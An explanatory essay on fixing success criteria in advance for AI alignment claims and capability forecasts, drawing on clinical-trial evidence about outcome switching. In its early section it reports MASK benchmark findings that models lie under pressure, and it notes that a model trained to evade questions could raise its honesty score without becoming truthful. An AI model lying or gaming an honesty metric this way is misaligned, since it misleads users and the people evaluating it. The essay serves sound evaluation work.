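# Pre-specifying success criteria for alignment research claims and capability forecasts

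## What it means to fix success criteria in advance

Pre-specifying success criteria means writing down what will count as success or failure before anyone has seen the evidence. Medicine has practised it longest. According to Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries. Psychologists and economists adopted the practice later, after a run of failed replications. In one large 2015 replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

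Fixing success criteria in advance is a new practice in artificial intelligence. It is needed for claims about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and for capability forecasts, which predict what AI systems will be able to do and by when. The people who make these claims and forecasts often grade them too. The result is a *self-graded scorecard*, a list of someone's verdicts on their own claims or forecasts.

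### Two statements and the evidence that could fit them

A higher score on factual questions may not show that a training method makes a model more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many tests presented as measures of honesty only measure accuracy. They define a model as inaccurate when its belief is false, and as lying when it states something that contradicts its belief to get someone to accept it. They first pressure the model to misstate a fact, for instance by having it write a press statement for a client whom the truth would embarrass. Then they ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms to find the model's belief, and compare the answers. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 87%) but less honest (minus 60%). In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a Dutch evaluation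 of models for government use, GPT-5 similarly ranked first on factuality and last on honesty.

Choosing the MASK benchmark also leaves the claim unsettled, because its honesty score is one minus the share of examples on which the model lies, and evasive answers do not count as lies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of examples, which gives it a score of about 73%, yet no model in the comparison was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time. Training a model to evade questions would raise its score without making it tell the truth more often.

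Ren and colleagues also tried two remedies on Llama 2, an open model that comes in several sizes. They tested a standing instruction to be honest and a training method that pushes the model's internal activity towards the pattern seen under honest prompts. On the smaller version, the instruction gained 12.2 points and the training 6.6; on the larger one, the instruction gained 8.8 and the training 13.1. A researcher could therefore make either remedy look better by choosing which version to report. Both remedies left plenty of lying, so it is accurate to call the treated models "more honest" but not "honest".

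Now a forecast: "AI will do a researcher's job by 2028." This is close to what company heads have predicted. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expects an automated AI researcher by that year, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in 2025 thought one was "a few years away". (OpenAI has already declared, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that by its own measurements it reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern".)

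A generous grader could have called the forecast fulfilled in September 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that by then the best systems were completing AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, some staff at leading companies were delegating all their coding, and an automated pipeline had written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. A strict grader could have called the forecast unfulfilled, citing the same source's report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete.

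The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described AI first speeding researchers up, then handling sub-tasks while people set the direction, and finally running whole research cycles alone. Any of these stages could loosely count as doing a researcher's job. Another problem, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, is that the most informative data, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, belong to the laboratories, whose staff have incentives to stress AI's contribution.

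### From claim to score

Between a statement like these and a line on a scorecard lie five steps, and each leaves a choice open until somebody closes it.

1. State the claim. The open choice is its scope. More honest than what: the same model before training, or a rival's? Does "a researcher" mean a new graduate or the head of a team?

2. Fix the criterion. A *success criterion* is a written condition, fixed in advance, under which a claim or forecast counts as fulfilled. A *failure criterion* is the matching condition under which it counts as refuted or missed. The two need not meet in the middle. A result that satisfies some stated part or degree of the success criterion, but not all of it, is *partial fulfilment*. What stays open here is the measure, the threshold and the deadline. Researchers who record many measures can name a *primary outcome*, the one measure (or the few) on which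 to judge the study, and every other measure is then secondary.

3. Gather the evidence. Someone has to choose the model version, the prompts, the number of runs, the point at which to stop and the answers to throw out. Someone also chooses what to publish. *Selective reporting* is publishing some results and withholding others because of what they show.

4. Give a verdict. For a forecast this is its *resolution*, the decision, at a set date and by stated rules, on whether it came true. The *resolver* is the person, panel or program that decides. The open choice is who that will be and how much they know. A *blinded assessor* judges an outcome without knowing which result would favour which side, and so has nothing to lean towards.

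5. Combine the verdicts. Eight hits out of ten make a fine record. If the forecaster made fourteen forecasts and dropped four that went badly, the record is eight out of fourteen. The weight given to partial fulfilment is open as well.

*Preregistration* means placing a time-stamped study plan on public record before collecting or seeing the data, which settles some of these choices early. How many it settles depends on the plan. A *pre-analysis plan* is a detailed one that states the measures, tests and decision rules the study will use. In a *Registered Report*, a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before any results exist, so an appealing result no longer helps the paper get published. *Outcome switching* means adding, dropping, promoting, demoting or redefining outcomes after fixing the plan, without saying so. It is hard to catch without a public record of the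 plan. Medical researchers have measured how often it happens in trials.

Time-stamping a claim achieves little by itself. Someone who registers "AI will do a researcher's job by 2028" has fixed almost nothing except the deadline.

*The Preregistration Revolution*, by Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, argues for preregistration but acknowledges that the support was theoretical and correlational, with too little experimental evidence to show that it makes findings more reproducible. Vaccaro cites later studies in which preregistered work reports smaller effects and more null results. One would expect this if preregistration curbs inflated results, but researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful to begin with.

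### The arithmetic of free choice

Suppose a training method does nothing at all. Its developer measures 12 outcomes and tests each at the usual 5% significance level, so that any one test of a useless method passes by luck one time in twenty. A single test correctly comes up empty with probability 0.95. If the outcomes are independent, meaning that luck on one has no bearing on luck on another, all 12 come up empty with probability 0.95^12, or 0.54. The chance that at least one passes is the remainder:

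1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46

A developer who may pick the outcome afterwards therefore has nearly an even chance of a "significant" improvement from a method that does nothing.

| Independent outcomes tested | Chance that at least one passes by luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 12 | 46% |
| 20 | 64% |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the problem to drug companies using the case of two outcomes. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reproduces its explanation.

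These figures assume each test has a 5% chance of a false success. Many tests are two-sided, however, and half of their false positives go against the developer's claim. A developer who counts only the favorable ones has a 2.5% chance of a false success on each outcome, and a 26% chance of at least one across 12 outcomes. That is still about five times what a reader would assume from a "5% test".

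Correlation between outcomes also lowers the chance of a lucky pass. Two honesty benchmarks that put similar questions to the same model tend to rise and fall together, so the second adds less of an independent chance to pass. If the 12 outcomes are really four things, each measured three times with perfect agreement, the chance of a lucky pass is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. If all 12 measure the same thing with perfect agreement, it is back to 5%.

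A study of a useless method still averages 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 lucky passes whether its twelve outcomes are independent or identical, so a hundred such studies will produce about 60. These passes will be spread over about 46 studies if the outcomes are independent, but concentrated in about five studies, with 12 passes each, if they are identical. A claim that a method "passed on all twelve measures" may therefore rest on one lucky result.

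The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 12 tests, the threshold for each becomes about 0.4%, which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to just under 5%. Readers can apply the correction only if they know how many tests were run. If they see one outcome and never hear of the other eleven, they will leave the threshold at 5%. Requiring success on every outcome is a poor substitute because it can reject methods that work. If a method works and each of 12 independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting it, all 12 will pass only 7% of the time.

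Choosing the criterion afterward also inflates the apparent success of forecasts, even though they involve no significance test. Suppose the stages that the interviewed researchers described had these odds for 2028: 95% that AI speeds researchers up, 70% that it handles sub-tasks alone, and 20% that it runs whole research cycles. If each later stage includes the earlier ones, the chance that at least one reading of the forecast comes true is the chance of the easiest, 95%. A forecaster who can choose the reading in 2028 gets the credit due to a 20% prediction for making one that was 95% likely to come true.

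### How honest people inflate their results

An honest researcher can have this problem even if she runs only one test. Nosek and colleagues discuss this possibility, which the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called the garden of forking paths. She may have chosen her analysis because of how the data looked, and would have chosen another had they looked different. Although she ran one test, the number of chances she had to get a positive result can't be known, perhaps even by her.

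Suppose a developer trains a model for honesty and finds that it now avoids answering when under pressure. There are reasonable arguments both for and against counting this as honest. Having already seen the results, the developer may sincerely find whichever argument makes them look better more persuasive.

Vaccaro shows how much such choices can change a result. She tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift toward a number seen earlier, in 2,430 versions of the same experiment. The versions differed in choices such as the model family, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse. Experiments on people also involve many choices, but they offer far fewer combinations, and recruiting and paying participants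 limits how many anyone can try. Researchers can try many more with an AI model because each run takes seconds and costs pennies.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known, can also distort people's memory of their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students to put probabilities on possible results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. After the visits, they asked the students, without warning, to reproduce their own numbers. About three-quarters tended to remember giving higher odds than they had to events they believed had happened. The share rose from 67% when the questionnaires were two weeks apart to 84% when they were three to six months apart, and capability forecasts usually run for longer than that. For events the students believed had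 not happened, they showed no downward shift that could be distinguished from chance.

The wider evidence for hindsight bias is weaker than its reputation suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat a related experiment that Fischhoff published in 1975. One succeeded, in 2021, and two failed, one of them in 2025. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* may explain some of the disagreement, because it measures the parts of the bias separately. Participants' memories of what they had expected moved towards the outcome, but their ratings of how foreseeable and how inevitable it had been went down. The memory effect is the one that matters when someone grades an old forecast without a written record, and the evidence for it is stronger.

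In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) surveyed 351 people presenting posters at conferences. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that whether a presenter had preregistered was unrelated to how expected the results seemed afterwards (a correlation of −0.01). This is evidence against the common argument that registering a plan preserves a researcher's sense of surprise. It is much weaker evidence against registration itself, because a grader can still look up what the forecaster wrote in a dated document, however obvious the result feels by then.

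### Exploratory and confirmatory work

*Confirmatory* research tests a hypothesis that the researcher specified in advance. *Exploratory* research searches data for patterns that suggest hypotheses. An observation can suggest a hypothesis or test one, but it can't do both for the same hypothesis. A developer who looks at 12 outcomes and notices that the trained model admits its mistakes more often has found something worth pursuing, but the same data can't be used to claim significance at the 5% level.

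Allowing only confirmatory work would be a mistake, because researchers entering a new area often have little basis for predictions, and some of the best findings are surprises. In *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science*, Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou (2018) respond to the complaint that preregistration stifles creativity. They argue that researchers first generate ideas and then test them, and that each stage makes the other more effective. Readers need to know which stage a finding comes from so that they can treat an exploratory finding as one result picked from many. Without that label, they will mistake a fluke that had a 46% chance of appearing for one that had a 5% chance.

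Labeling an analysis as exploratory takes little effort. DeHaven (2017), in *10 Tips for Making a Great Preregistration*, advises researchers to number their planned tests and to mark as exploratory any analysis they cannot fully specify beforehand. Vaccaro recommends that they also disclose their pilot work. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is ordinary development, but researchers may have chosen the fifteenth because it gave the answer they expected, so readers should know about the other fourteen.

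The label sometimes applies to a correction to a flawed measure. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* preregistered a measure of hindsight bias. The psychologists then realised that it would show only whether people remembered being more or less confident than they had been, not whether those memories had shifted towards actual performance. They replaced the measure and said so in the paper, so readers can discount the result if they disagree with the change.

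An exploratory finding can also become confirmatory if it holds up in a separate test. Nosek and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Researchers can set aside part of the data before exploring and test the idea on that part, or they can write down the design that produced the finding and run it again. AI researchers are unusually well placed to do the second. Each run takes seconds and costs pennies, which makes it easy to search 2,430 versions of an experiment, but also to rerun the one that looked best with the outcome, the threshold and the prompts written down first.

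## Outcome switching in clinical trials: how common it is and what it does to results

A large clinical trial takes years and needs new patients, so doctors can seldom rerun one the way an AI researcher reruns an experiment. They depend instead on investigators following the trial's original plan. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals stopped considering trials that had not registered publicly before enrolling patients, so anyone can now compare the outcomes investigators registered with the ones they published. Many research teams have made this comparison, and their findings are the best available evidence of what happens when people set success criteria in advance but nobody enforces them.

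### Five ways to change a primary outcome

Researchers usually classify outcome changes using an approach from An-Wen Chan and colleagues, who compared trial protocols with the resulting articles in 2004. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* reports that investigators had changed, omitted or introduced at least one primary outcome in 51 of 82 trials (62%). Later researchers settled on five categories of change.

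In an invented trial of a depression drug, the investigators register a depression score at 12 weeks as the primary outcome and sleep quality as a secondary one. The table shows how they could depart from that plan. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) found a change in 130 trials, and the right-hand column shows how often each kind occurred among them.

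| Change | What the article does | Trials, of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Omits the registered primary outcome | Never mentions the depression score | 66 |
| Introduces a new primary outcome | Judges the drug on days off work, which nobody registered | 40 |
| Changes the timing | Gives the depression score at 6 weeks | 17 |
| Demotes the primary outcome | Lists the depression score as secondary | 6 |
| Promotes a secondary outcome | Judges the drug on sleep quality | 1 |

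The mix of discrepancy types varies. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that changed timing was the most common type among 76 gastroenterology and liver trials with a discrepancy, occurring in 32 of them.

Investigators can make several of these changes in one trial. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) gives the example of an ultrasound treatment for tremor. The trial's investigators registered the severity of complications as their primary outcome and a tremor score as a secondary one. In their article, they judged the treatment by the change in hand tremor after three months, so they had omitted a measure of harm, promoted a measure of benefit and changed its timing.

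Classifying the changes takes judgement. In another trial from the same source, the investigators registered visual acuity at six months but published the three-year incidence of short-sightedness. The coders classified this as a change in timing, but they could just as reasonably have called it a new outcome.

The five categories also miss changes to the analysis. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* points out that investigators can keep the registered outcome but switch how they analyze it. For example, they might count only the patients who followed their treatment when the plan was to count everyone.

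### How often investigators do it

*Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 studies that had checked trials' published primary outcomes against a registry. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy. The figure was between 17% and 45% in the middle half of the studies, and the full range was from 0% (0 of 66 trials) to 100% (1 of 1).

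Some of that spread arises because investigators can edit their registry entries at any time, and the studies checked different versions. The median was 26% in the eighteen studies that used the entry as it stood when they checked, and 41% in the six that used only outcomes registered before the trial began. The first figure is probably lower because some investigators edit the entry afterwards to match the article, which hides the change from anyone who reads only the latest version. Six studies aren't many, but 41% is the better estimate of how often trials depart from their original plan. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review from November 2026, still quotes both figures.

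Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, retrieved every past version of the registry entries for 1,746 trials at German university medical centres and also read the articles for a random sample of 292. In 55% of the sample, the primary outcome had changed after the trial started, counting small wording changes that made an outcome more or less specific. In 23% the change was major, meaning that investigators had added, dropped, promoted or demoted a primary outcome. In 41 trials (14%), the latest registry entry matched the article perfectly and the change was visible only in the registry history. In 8% of all 1,746 trials, investigators altered the primary outcome in the registry after publishing their results.

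Almost none of them told their readers. Of the 161 trials in the sample with any change, two articles mentioned it.

*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies* provides the largest pooled estimate, combining 70 articles that covered 6,314 studies. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% had one in a secondary outcome. These ranges are confidence intervals for the average, and they suggest too much precision because results varied so much between articles. The prediction interval, which estimates the result of one more article of this kind, is 10% to 68% for primary outcomes. Many of the articles also did not record whether investigators had disclosed their changes, so the pooled figures include both disclosed and undisclosed changes. Where this was recorded, between 4% and 19% of the studies with a discrepancy had disclosed one.

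Newer studies show no clear sign of improvement. Shang and colleagues found a discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials (27%) published between 2017 and 2021. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine*, from May 2026, reports discrepancies in 8 of 45 trials (18%), but it compared articles with the last registry update, the version most favorable to investigators. Holst and colleagues found that more recently registered trials changed their registry entries less, but they found no such trend in mismatches between the latest entry and the article.

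The most recent estimate gives the share of outcomes that changed, rather than the share of trials. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026) compared the registry entries made before 150 trials began with the latest entries for the same trials, which included results. Of the 1,032 outcomes in the earlier entries, 20% were missing from the later ones, and 34% of the 1,260 outcomes in the later entries were new. These figures cover secondary as well as primary outcomes, so they can't be compared directly with the 31% from 2015.

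All of these figures depend on reviewers agreeing about what counts as a change. Chen and colleagues' two reviewers had a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Holst and colleagues' reviewers reached only 0.46 when they compared registry entries with articles, partly because some articles didn't identify which outcome was primary. About a third of trials seem to depart from their registered primary outcome, but a more exact figure depends on which definition of a change is used.

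### COMPare: 67 trials and 58 letters

Most research on outcome switching reports how often it happens without identifying the trials involved. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, also tried to get the record corrected. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015, and wrote to the journal about each one that had misreported its outcomes. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines that requires authors to report every prespecified outcome and to declare and explain any change made after the trial began.

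For each trial, a researcher looked for a public protocol dated before the trial began. Only 29 trials had one, so for the rest the team used the last registry entry from before the start. The researcher listed every planned outcome, searched the article and its appendices for each, and then listed any reported outcomes that were not in the plan. A second researcher checked the work and a senior academic repeated it. This took between one and seven hours per trial. The coders matched outcomes by meaning rather than exact wording. If the authors had declared a change in the article, the coders counted the outcome as correctly reported without judging the reason.

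The trial researchers correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new, an average of 5.4 per trial. They identified only 14% of all new outcomes as new.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
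| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 | 58 | 23 |

Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87%) needed a letter, but a single undeclared secondary outcome was enough to require one. Trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly reported 27 of their 28 primary outcomes, yet 20 of the 22 trials still needed letters. Thirteen of the 67 trials (19%) left out a planned primary outcome altogether, and this figure is more useful for judging whether trials' main claims rest on the measures their investigators first chose.

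The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. *The Lancet* gave readers two weeks to submit letters and took an average of 150 days to publish them. The letters led to one formal correction about outcomes, which was 149 words long and appeared in the *BMJ*.

#### What the editors said

COMPare's coders counted declared changes as correct, so authors could have avoided a letter by saying in the article what they had changed and why. The editors of *Annals* mistakenly took COMPare to be treating every change as bad science. They objected that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship" and that a plan can turn out to be wrong.

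*Annals* also called registry entries vague and out of date, and preferred to rely on protocols. None of its five trials had a publicly available protocol dated before the trial began, so outsiders could not have repeated the check its editors said they made. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* cited lack of space, but their papers had room for new outcomes, about four per trial in *JAMA* and three in the *New England Journal*. The *New England Journal* added that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took Goldacre's team up to seven hours per trial. It also said it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT.

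A more reasonable argument from *Annals* was that its editors had reviewed the documents for one trial and found nothing that would change the trial's interpretation. Many discrepancies are probably harmless, but an editor who sees only the reported outcomes can't tell what the missing ones would have shown.

The *New England Journal* also gave reporters a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's coding of one hepatitis C trial. Goldacre and colleagues reject all six. In one case, they say, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after it ended. They admit to two coding errors among 756 discrepancies. The COMPare team was judging its own work, and those two are only the errors that somebody noticed and the team accepted. But the team had put its coding sheets for every trial online, and the editors and authors had good reason to search them for mistakes.

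Goldacre's team followed its own rule by disclosing in the paper that it had added two outcomes not in the study's protocol.

#### What the trialists said

Twenty teams of trialists published replies. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) review them in a companion paper with the same short title, *COMPare*. Some replies were irrelevant, such as complaints that trials are hard work. Others asked readers to trust that the trialists had meant no harm, although the letters they were answering had not mentioned motives.

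The best reply came from researchers who ran a trial of drugs for resistant hypertension. They said they had published a detailed analysis plan before anyone locked the data or learned which patients had received which drug. If so, they could not have chosen outcomes to favour a drug. Goldacre's team answered that CONSORT requires researchers to declare any change made after a trial starts, even if they were still blinded when they made it. Both points seem right, because blinding protects against bias and disclosure lets readers check that it did. Checking this trial would have been difficult because different sets of outcomes appeared in different places, including two versions on ClinicalTrials.gov from the same year.

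One *BMJ* trial team objected to how COMPare counted undeclared outcomes. The team had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years, and COMPare counted each time point as a separate outcome, for a total of 21 undeclared ones. COMPare did this because a researcher with several time points can report the best one. But repeated measurements of the same patients are strongly correlated, so 21 of them offer far fewer than 21 independent chances of a lucky result. That trial also appears to account for most of the 25 undeclared outcomes in the *BMJ*'s three trials, which gave the journal the worst average of the five. The overall average of 5.4 undeclared outcomes per trial is therefore weaker evidence than the 76% figure.

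### Whether the changes inflate results

Even common outcome switching could do little damage if investigators switched for reasons unrelated to their results. To find out, researchers have measured how many changes favour statistical significance, such as dropping a nonsignificant primary outcome or promoting a significant secondary one. In *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies*, between 49% and 66% of the outcome discrepancies favoured significance.

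That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because when an outcome vanishes from an article, its result usually vanishes too, and the checker has to guess. Shang and colleagues allowed missing outcomes to count as non-significant, reasoning that non-significant results tend to go missing, which assumes part of what they were trying to show. If switching helped trials get significant results, we would also expect trials with discrepancies to report more of them. Across seven articles in the 2023 review, they did not, and may have reported slightly fewer.

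Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues (2015), in *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found the opposite in 13,238 trials. Those whose primary outcome changed after completion had 1.53 times the odds of a significant result. However, their automated test flagged 95% of all the trials as having changed their primary outcome, and they acknowledge that some of those changes may have been typographical. The evidence that investigators report outcomes selectively is firmer. In the cohorts covered by *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, significant outcomes had 2.2 to 4.7 times the odds of being fully reported.

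#### The size of the distortion

Chen and colleagues measured effect sizes instead of counting significant results. They drew a random sample of trials published from 2011 to 2015 and kept the 389 with a clear primary outcome registered before the trial finished. In 130 of them (33%), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. They could calculate an effect size for 338 trials, including 100 in which the primary outcome had changed.

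They expressed each effect as an odds ratio. The odds of a bad result are the number of patients who have it divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds under the new treatment divided by the odds under the comparison. A value of 1 means no difference, and lower values favour the treatment. Chen and colleagues then divided the pooled odds ratio of the trials that had changed their outcome by that of the trials that hadn't:

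ratio of odds ratios = (odds ratio, changed trials) ÷ (odds ratio, unchanged trials) = 0.84

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.73 to 0.96. The paper describes the ratio of 0.84 as a 16% larger effect, which can mislead. Suppose half the patients in a comparison group do badly, and trials that kept their outcome find an odds ratio of 0.80. About 44% of treated patients then do badly, a gain of 5.6 percentage points. Trials that changed their outcome would find an odds ratio of 0.80 × 0.84, or 0.67, so about 40% of treated patients would do badly. The gain would be 9.8 points, about three-quarters larger.

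However, the result depends on the 74 trials that compared more than two groups of patients, for instance several doses of a drug. When Chen and colleagues left these out, the ratio rose to 0.96, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.11, and the difference nearly vanished. They say that none of their alternative analyses changed the result materially, but this one seems to have.

Switching may do the most harm in trials with several groups, because investigators can choose which groups to compare as well as which outcome to report. Alternatively, a few unusual trials may have produced the whole effect. The 74 trials were 22% of the total but supplied 43% of the comparisons. The data can't separate these explanations. They also don't rule out a distortion of the original size, because the interval for the remaining trials still includes 0.84.

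Chen and colleagues also compared trials that switched outcomes with different trials that did not. The trials that switched were more likely to have public funding, and 30% of them either did not analyse patients in their assigned groups or left this unclear, compared with 18% of the others. Adjusting for such differences moved the ratio only slightly, to 0.81, but investigators who switch outcomes may be careless in ways that nobody recorded.

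### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reports a more dramatic result. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

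Their best evidence that registration mattered comes from the later group. Twelve of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, about half the later trials might have claimed success, close to the rate before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since about 60% used a placebo in both periods. Unpublished failures are an unlikely cause because nearly all of the institute's large trials are published. The gap in success rates also remains when the trials are sorted by the outcomes Kaplan and Irvin list. Among trials judged on deaths or clinical events such as heart attacks, roughly 7 of 14 succeeded in the early period and 1 of 21 in the later one. Sorting matters because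 many early trials measured things like artery width or blood pressure, which are easier to change than deaths, so a shift towards harder outcomes might have lowered the success rate.

Even so, the comparison can't isolate the effect of registration. Every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute had become directly involved in running nearly 80% of the trials. Other reporting standards had also tightened. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

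The paper's tables also show that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Registration could have stopped the investigators in those trials from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have shaped the original designs. If the trials were already better planned and more closely supervised in the 1990s, some of the fall in success rates would have happened without a registry.

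### What carries over to AI research

Outcome switching is just as possible in alignment research, since it doesn't depend on having patients. A developer who plans to judge a training method on an honesty benchmark but publishes a factuality score instead has introduced a new primary outcome. One who plans to test the final model but reports an earlier saved version because it scored better has changed when the outcome is measured.

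The lesson about enforcement also applies to alignment research and capability forecasts. Medicine has laws, public registries and journals that promise to check, yet about a third of trials still depart from their primary outcome. Giving people the plan may not be enough. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies* cites an experiment in which medical journals sent peer reviewers information about a study's registration, with no detectable effect on discrepancies. Somebody has to be responsible for comparing the paper with the plan, using the plan's earliest version and its edit history.

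Checking trials for changed outcomes has become much cheaper since COMPare. Ying and colleagues used OpenAI language models, now old, to break each registered outcome into parts, such as the measurement, the cutoff and the time point, and compare the parts across versions. The models found 96% of the missing outcomes and 98% of the added ones, for between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial. The human raters saw a model's answer before giving their own, which may have made the agreement look better than it was. The program also can't determine whether a change was justified. It would suit AI research well as a way of finding changes for a person to review, provided that researchers had registered something to compare.

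The prevalence figures don't carry over to AI because the evidence comes mostly from medicine. Of the 89 articles in the 2023 review, 81 dealt with medicine, three with psychology and one with economics. Looser kinds of health research offer a hint of what to expect in AI. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias*, from May 2026, examined studies that track a health measure before and after an intervention, without randomising anyone. In 31 of the 42 studies, at least one outcome differed between the protocol and the report, and the researchers justified only 28% of the differences. AI developers work without most of medicine's safeguards, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

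Chen and colleagues' figure of 0.84 can't be applied to AI experiments either, because it describes odds ratios in trials and may depend on the trials with several groups. If switching does the most harm in those trials, AI experiments are at high risk, because they routinely compare several methods on several models. For example, Ren and colleagues tested two honesty remedies on two sizes of Llama 2, which already gave them four results to choose from.

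AI developers also lack the hypertension team's defence. Investigators in a blinded trial can revise an outcome before they know which treatment is doing better. Developers usually see scores during training, so they seldom change a criterion partway through without knowing some of the results, even when they have a good reason for the change.

Forecasts resemble clinical trials less than experiments do. They have no comparison group, so the evidence on inflated effects doesn't apply to them. Forecasters can still omit a prediction or extend its deadline, both of which fit Chan's categories. They can also keep the wording and change what it means, for example by deciding in 2028 that "a researcher's job" covers only the coding. Ying and colleagues' more detailed comparison would reveal this if the forecaster had written down the measurement and the cutoff at the start.

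## Writing criteria for success and for failure

Readers can check a result against a plan only if the plan includes a measurement and a cutoff, and public statements about AI often include neither. In October 2025 OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. Only the date was specific, although The Information called this a "very specific prediction". OpenAI defined the intern later, in stages, and published the last version of the definition when it announced that it had succeeded.

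### The parts of a criterion

A full criterion has seven parts. The table fills them in for an invented claim, that a training method makes a model more honest.

| Part | The honesty claim, filled in |
|---|---|
| System | Version 2 of the model after the training, compared with version 2 before it |
| Measure | Share of test questions on which the model contradicts its own stated belief |
| Threshold | At least 10 percentage points lower after the training |
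| Conditions | 1,000 new questions, one attempt each, no added instruction to be honest |
| Date | Testing ends by 1 March 2027, 23:59 UTC |
| Source of evidence | A public file of every question and answer |
| Edge cases | If the share of evasive answers rises by more than 5 points, the claim fails |

The last row covers a loophole in the MASK benchmark, where a model can raise its honesty score by dodging questions. A developer who knows about a loophole can close it before the test by adding one line to the criteria. If someone proposes that line after the test, people will read it as an excuse or an attack, depending on who proposed it.

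The conditions of a test can matter as much as the choice of system. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by the AI testing group METR, every participant had eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study limited human hours. A limit on computing costs might have produced a different ratio, and "AI speeds up research" could have described either result.

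FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* advises writers to decide which event counts and to name the document or announcement that would prove it. Doing this early also shows when the only proof will be in a company's internal logs, which outsiders can't see.

Dates need care too. The forecasting platform Metaculus tells question writers to specify units precisely, write dates in full and give the time zone. "By September" can mean before the month begins or before it ends, and OpenAI announced its success on 6 September, between those two deadlines.

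### The clairvoyance test

Metaculus also asks question writers to apply a test it credits to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future could settle it without asking what the writer meant.

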